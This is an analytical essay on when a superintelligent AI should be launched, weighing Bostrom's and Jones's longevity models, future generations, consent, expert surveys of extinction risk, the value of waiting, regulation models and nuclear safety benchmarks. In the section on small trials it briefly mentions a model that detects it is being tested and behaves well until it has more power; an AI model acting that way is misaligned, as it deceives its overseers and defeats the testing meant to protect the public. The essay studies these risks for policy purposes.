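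The plan also requires somebody to stop when a launch would be most profitable. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because the pause ends by itself when rivals catch up. But he says current leads last only a few months. A pause that long might cover the fastest period of research in the example above but not the year after it, unless rivals agreed to stop too.

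Bostrom lists many ways a longer pause imposed by governments could go wrong. Development might move to secret or military projects, or to less careful countries. Computing power could keep growing during the pause, making AI advance dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and the agency enforcing it could become oppressive. These worries are reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so they don't show that a government pause would do more harm than good. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In a note at the start of the online version, he advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

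### Will AI really make people live longer?

Jones and Bostrom both assume, but do not show, that AI would lengthen people's lives. Jones assumes that it might halve the death rate, and Bostrom that success would cut it by a factor of 35. If Jones's second model used Bostrom's death rates, with risk aversion of 2, its cutoff would be about 72 per cent. Much of the difference between their conclusions therefore comes from what they assume about medicine.

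The medical results so far, from AlphaFold to breast screening, are very weak evidence for such large gains. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could speed up medical progress enormously. That may be true, but even a good treatment for ageing would need trials, factories and doctors before it reached everyone.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that even a small chance of living for 1,400 years is worth a lot, but this reply works well only for people who care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Suppose a successful superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of bringing such long lives, and people otherwise had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so a launch would be worthwhile at any risk below 77 per cent. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before, the cutoff falls to about 7 per cent.

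Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom accepts this and says that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold might help slow ageing, so people may not need superintelligence to live well beyond a normal lifespan.

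### The people who aren't born yet

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. The choice greatly affects the result. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives. If their lives count as much as ours, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a billion lives on average, or 16 times the number of people who die in a year. A year's delay would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point.

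In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this omission especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. Häggström worries that people will treat the paper as a recommendation to go faster, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state this limit clearly, and says that choosing the best timing would require considering other important factors. But his comparison with surgery fails outside that limit, because other people live on when a patient dies in an operation, whereas extinction would leave nobody.

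One reply is that people who never exist lose nothing, so we owe more to those who are already here. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to giving AI a special moral framework when we judge housing and medical policy with ordinary tools. Governments do spend most of their effort on living citizens, but many living people also want humanity to continue after they die, and Häggström says he is one of them. Bostrom argues that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out, because the young care about their grandparents just as the old care about their grandchildren, but this covers only relatives who are already alive.

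However, giving future people more weight can also raise the acceptable risk. Jones tested this in the version of his model where AI makes everyone infinitely rich. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI had no effect on the death rate. But if AI halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer.

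That result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could build the same AI more safely in 50 years, most future generations would get the longer lives anyway, and waiting would mainly make it more likely that those generations exist. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then make calculations like his.

### A gamble that others take for you

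A surgeon asks for the patient's permission, but launching a superintelligence would also endanger people who had not agreed to it. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey to support this, and Bostrom cites none to show that people would accept the risks in his tables.

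The models also don't account for how unfairly the harm might be distributed. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many people would find extinction worse. Bostrom likewise says in a footnote that his probability of doom could represent the expected share of people killed. By that reasoning, it would be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Hardly anyone would approve of that, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

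Waiting is also imposed on people, though. About 62 million die each year, and some of them would have taken the risk. Bostrom points out that old, ill and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

Bostrom's timing formula shows how much people's interests can differ. If research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying in the next year should want to launch when the risk falls to about 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that he hopes AI would give everyone. Unless AI also made life much better, that person would gain nothing from an early launch and should want to wait for as long as they stay healthy and the risk keeps falling. A worldwide vote could force the dying to wait or the young to accept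 the risk of an early launch, depending on whether the young or the old, ill and poor prevailed.

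## How should one decide when the odds are unknown and the harm cannot be undone?

A society can use Jones's and Bostrom's models to decide how much risk to accept, but somebody still has to estimate how large the risk is. Experts disagree about this so much that the same calculation can lead to opposite decisions.

### How far apart the experts are

The newest large survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the research project AI Impacts. It asked people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the break-ins of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3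 per cent. About half the respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and about a quarter at 25 per cent or more.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of that risk from 241 language models. It also reports that answers to the same question in an earlier survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The models' agreement with experts adds little evidence, because the models were probably repeating published surveys.

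Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions took a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, some of whom are very worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)).

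The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures. In spring 2026 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median expert said 5 per cent by 2100 and the median superforecaster 2.4 per cent, according to Insider.gr's report of a Bloomberg article. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to listen to them, but they earned it on questions that were settled within a few years.

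In a November poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). A scientist can reasonably decline to give an estimate, but a government without one still has to decide whether to allow a launch.

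Imagine a launch that will either bring a gain of 100 or cause a loss of 1,000. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Other estimates give very different results:

| Chance of disaster | Whose estimate | Value of launching |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | Median superforecaster | 74 |
| 5% | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 45 |
| 10% | Median researcher, AI Impacts | −10 |
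| 18.3% | Mean researcher, AI Impacts | −101 |

The launch is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 9 per cent, and some of the experts' estimates are above that figure while others are below it. The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked about different disasters and dates. But people who answered identical questions also disagreed widely, so better wording wouldn't be enough to make them agree.

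### The value of waiting

People can also put off the decision and try to find out more. In the example of the launch with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, suppose a delay reduces the expected value by 5. If research during the delay reveals whether the launch is dangerous, people can go ahead in the 95 per cent of cases where it's safe and cancel it in the rest. Waiting is then worth 95 − 5, or 90, twice the 45 that launching now is worth. If they learn nothing, they face the same gamble after the delay, so waiting is worth 45 − 5, or 40.

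Nobody knows in advance whether the research will succeed, but waiting is the better choice if the chance of learning the truth is above 10 per cent. An imperfect test can also justify waiting. If a test catches four out of five dangerous systems and wrongly fails one safe system in ten, waiting for the result is worth about 70.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle in a 1974 paper on whether to preserve or develop natural areas. People who cut down a redwood forest give up a choice they would still have if they left it standing. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more should count the loss of that choice against an irreversible act, even if they aren't averse to risk.

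The argument for waiting depends on the harm being permanent. If operators could shut a bad system down after losing only 40, launching now would be worth 95 − 2, or 93, slightly more than waiting. A chatbot on a company's own servers is closer to this case. Publishing a model's weights is more like cutting down the forest, because it can't be undone.

Waiting can do permanent harm too. The figure of 5 for the harm of waiting has to include the people who die during the delay, and if the true figure were above 50, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if it was certain to reveal the truth. A safe and very capable AI might also protect people from other disasters. If those disasters carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and research cuts the risk from launching the AI by a tenth each year, people should stop waiting once the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, because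 another year of research would then remove only about as much risk as the other disasters add.

Forecasters agree to some extent that more time would help. According to Insider.gr, both the optimists and the pessimists among the institute's forecasters thought the risk would be substantially lower if AI advanced more slowly, and both groups' estimates roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. These are still opinions, but the two groups disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement here carries some weight.

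### When slower adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that is improving faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology can be disastrously misused, but each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it's safe. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage they do grows as the technology becomes more productive.

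A sector should adopt the new technology when the damage it could do there each year after a disaster, divided by what it produces there, is below a limit *L*. In a simplified case where the technology suits every sector equally well, the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) becomes

*L* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − *x*)/(*μλη*) − *x*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ)]

Here *x* is the old technology's productivity as a share of the new one's, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly chance of a disaster, and *η* is the chance that a sector then can't switch back.

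In an example with invented figures, the old technology is 80 per cent as productive as the new one. Productivity grows by 2 per cent a year with the old technology and 3 per cent with the new, and society discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. The new technology has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, and half the sectors couldn't switch back. The limit is then about 1.3, so only sectors with fairly low potential damage should adopt. After seven and a half years without a disaster, the probability of danger has fallen to 5 per cent and the limit has risen to about 2.6. Sectors therefore adopt the technology gradually, with the riskiest last.

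In the model, a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the new technology improves by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the limit starts at about 1.1 and reaches only 2.0 after the same seven and a half years. Faster improvement will bring larger gains later, but also more damage in any sector that can't stop using the technology.

Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector would help but usually wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they prefer a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors. For example, a regulator might let AI write adverts years before letting it run a power grid.

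The case for delay can fail when people learn about harm by using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that if regulators learn from real use instead, faster adoption is generally better, because problems appear sooner and people can respond. This argument is stronger if regulators can withdraw the technology. It applies, for example, to a chatbot that makes pupils worse at writing, a harm nobody would discover in a laboratory.

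When a danger can't be undone, a small trial might provide the knowledge at less risk. If people could run the launch at one-fiftieth of its size, the worst loss would be 20, and at a 5 per cent chance the expected loss would be only 1. A trial that revealed the danger would make the whole plan worth about 94, more than waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who doesn't know how a developer will learn about harm. They recommend something like a "regulatory sandbox", in which the developer can experiment freely up to a hard limit.

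Some of the most serious dangers might not appear in a small trial. A model that detects it is being tested may behave well until it has more power, and 1,200 agents can do things together that one agent can't. Both economic models also leave out accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Precaution and its victims

Many governments have a rule for acting under uncertainty, called the precautionary principle. The weaker version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists and campaigners in Wisconsin, requires people who want to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

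The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak version, which mostly rejects a bad excuse for doing nothing. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions can also kill people. The strong version seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, a drug regulator that demands more evidence protects some patients from side effects, but others die waiting for treatment.

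Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how large this effect can be. The country shut down its reactors and replaced much of their output with imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities by 2014. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The reactors might have caused another disaster if they had kept running, but shutting them down also did harm.

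Applied to AI, the strong version of the principle would ban breast-screening software until its makers proved it safe. The Swedish trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, so keeping it from 100,000 women would leave about 140 cancers undetected at screening. The strong version would therefore also forbid the ban, because the ban risks lives. Under the weak version, governments needn't wait for proof that AI could cause a catastrophe before they regulate it, but the principle doesn't tell them how strict to be.

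In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and later work, Sunstein makes a narrower case for caution using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks the rule can be sensible when people can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, and avoiding it wouldn't require giving up too much or create dangers just as bad.

Without the condition about cost, maximin leads to absurd choices. In the launch example, the worst outcome of launching is a loss of 1,000, while never launching loses nothing, so maximin rules out launching. It would still do so if the possible gain were a million instead of 100, or if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

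Advanced AI only partly meets the conditions for using maximin. The worst outcome would clearly be a catastrophe. The odds are very uncertain but not completely unknown, and for common harms such as fraud there is enough data to calculate ordinary expected values. Whether AI meets the last condition depends on the precaution. A permanent worldwide ban would mean giving up a great deal, and it would leave people more exposed to diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Outside testing, screening of DNA orders and a few months' delay before a powerful model's weights become public would mean giving up far less, so the case for them under maximin is strong.

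Precautions that require only a small sacrifice may not be enough, however. If preventing the catastrophe would take a very large one, people have to judge how likely the catastrophe is before they can decide whether to make that sacrifice, and the experts' disagreement becomes a problem again.

### Changing the order of inventions

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002, and it is now usually called differential technology development. It means speeding up protective and low-risk technologies relative to dangerous ones. A 2022 paper by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

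- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as better monitoring of agents might.
- Defensive technologies protect people from outside, like vaccines against an engineered virus.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits at lower risk. A narrow system such as AlphaFold could be one, if the alternative were a general system that did the same work.

The time between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of a defence matters more than how fast either develops. If AI helps people make a new kind of virus in 2030 and a good defence arrives in 2033, the world is exposed for three years. At a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, the total risk is about 6 per cent. Delaying the danger by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year would cut the exposure to one year and the risk to 2 per cent, without permanently stopping either technology.

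This requires predicting which technologies will be dangerous, which people often do badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that developers expected facial recognition to make daily life easier, but authoritarian governments now use it to control people. A protective technology can also speed up the dangerous one. For example, researchers concerned with safety helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. This made the models more obedient, but it also helped turn them into products that millions of people wanted, which intensified the race to build stronger ones.

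In computer security, attackers and defenders need the same skills, so developers can't build a model that helps only defenders. They can still decide who gets a model first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. They then have to predict how long the head start will last and how quickly defenders will use it.

Markets won't necessarily produce the safer order. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models a choice between two lines of research and finds that companies tend to crowd into the leading one, even when its possible harms make this inefficient. He concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research beforehand. That seems sensible for deepfakes or faulty medical software, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would kill everyone,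 because neither the company nor the courts would survive it.

The safest investments are technologies that would help whatever happens with AI. Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production would save lives in a natural pandemic as well as an engineered one, so governments can fund them without predicting which will come first.

### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

The people who decide whether to launch an AI system would have a larger share of the gains than of the losses. If a company kept 20 of the gain of 100 in the launch example but suffered only 50 of the loss of 1,000, because its shares can't fall below zero, it would profit on average from launching at any risk below about 29 per cent. For society as a whole, the limit is 9 per cent. The company's staff could be honest about the odds and still choose a launch that was bad for everyone else.

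In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI's users and the general public most vulnerable to its risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to developers and to governments and other bodies that set rules.

Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and if each had a veto, one refusal could block an AI launch, a pause or a vaccination campaign. Democracies therefore use laws, public inquiries and compensation as substitutes for individual consent. These work best when voters can later reverse a decision, which is a reason to require broader agreement before an irreversible AI launch than before an ordinary product goes on sale.

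The public hasn't agreed to the present pace of AI. In a September 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue, according to The Blaze's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). The poll took place during a week of alarming headlines and can't stand in for a vote. Most of the people at risk also live outside the United States and have no say in its laws. Researchers are divided too, with AI Impacts finding that 34 per cent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster and 34 per cent if it developed more slowly.

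A society can set limits on the risks it imposes on people, as Britain did for nuclear power. In 1988, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, the Health and Safety Executive said that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a large industrial plant. It regarded a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

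British nuclear regulators also say that the chance of a site having an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in 10 million. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.1 per cent, or roughly 1 in 4,500 a year. That is more than 20 times the regulators' 1 in 100,000 benchmark, and the disaster would kill at least 800 million people.

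Each individual's share of that risk is much smaller. If such a disaster killed exactly a tenth of humanity, each person's chance of dying in it would be about 1 in 45,000 a year, which is within Britain's limit for a single plant. Limits on individual risk are not enough for AI, because they don't distinguish scattered deaths from the loss of hundreds of millions of people at once.

AI regulators can copy only part of the nuclear method. Engineers estimate a reactor's risk from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and from calculations of which combinations of failures would release radiation. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that might hide their intentions, so a developer that claimed to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would mostly be guessing. Regulators could still require developers, like reactor operators, to make their case for safety and have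 outsiders examine it before switching a system on. They would also need a limit for the whole industry, since ten developers that each met the nuclear benchmark would together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.
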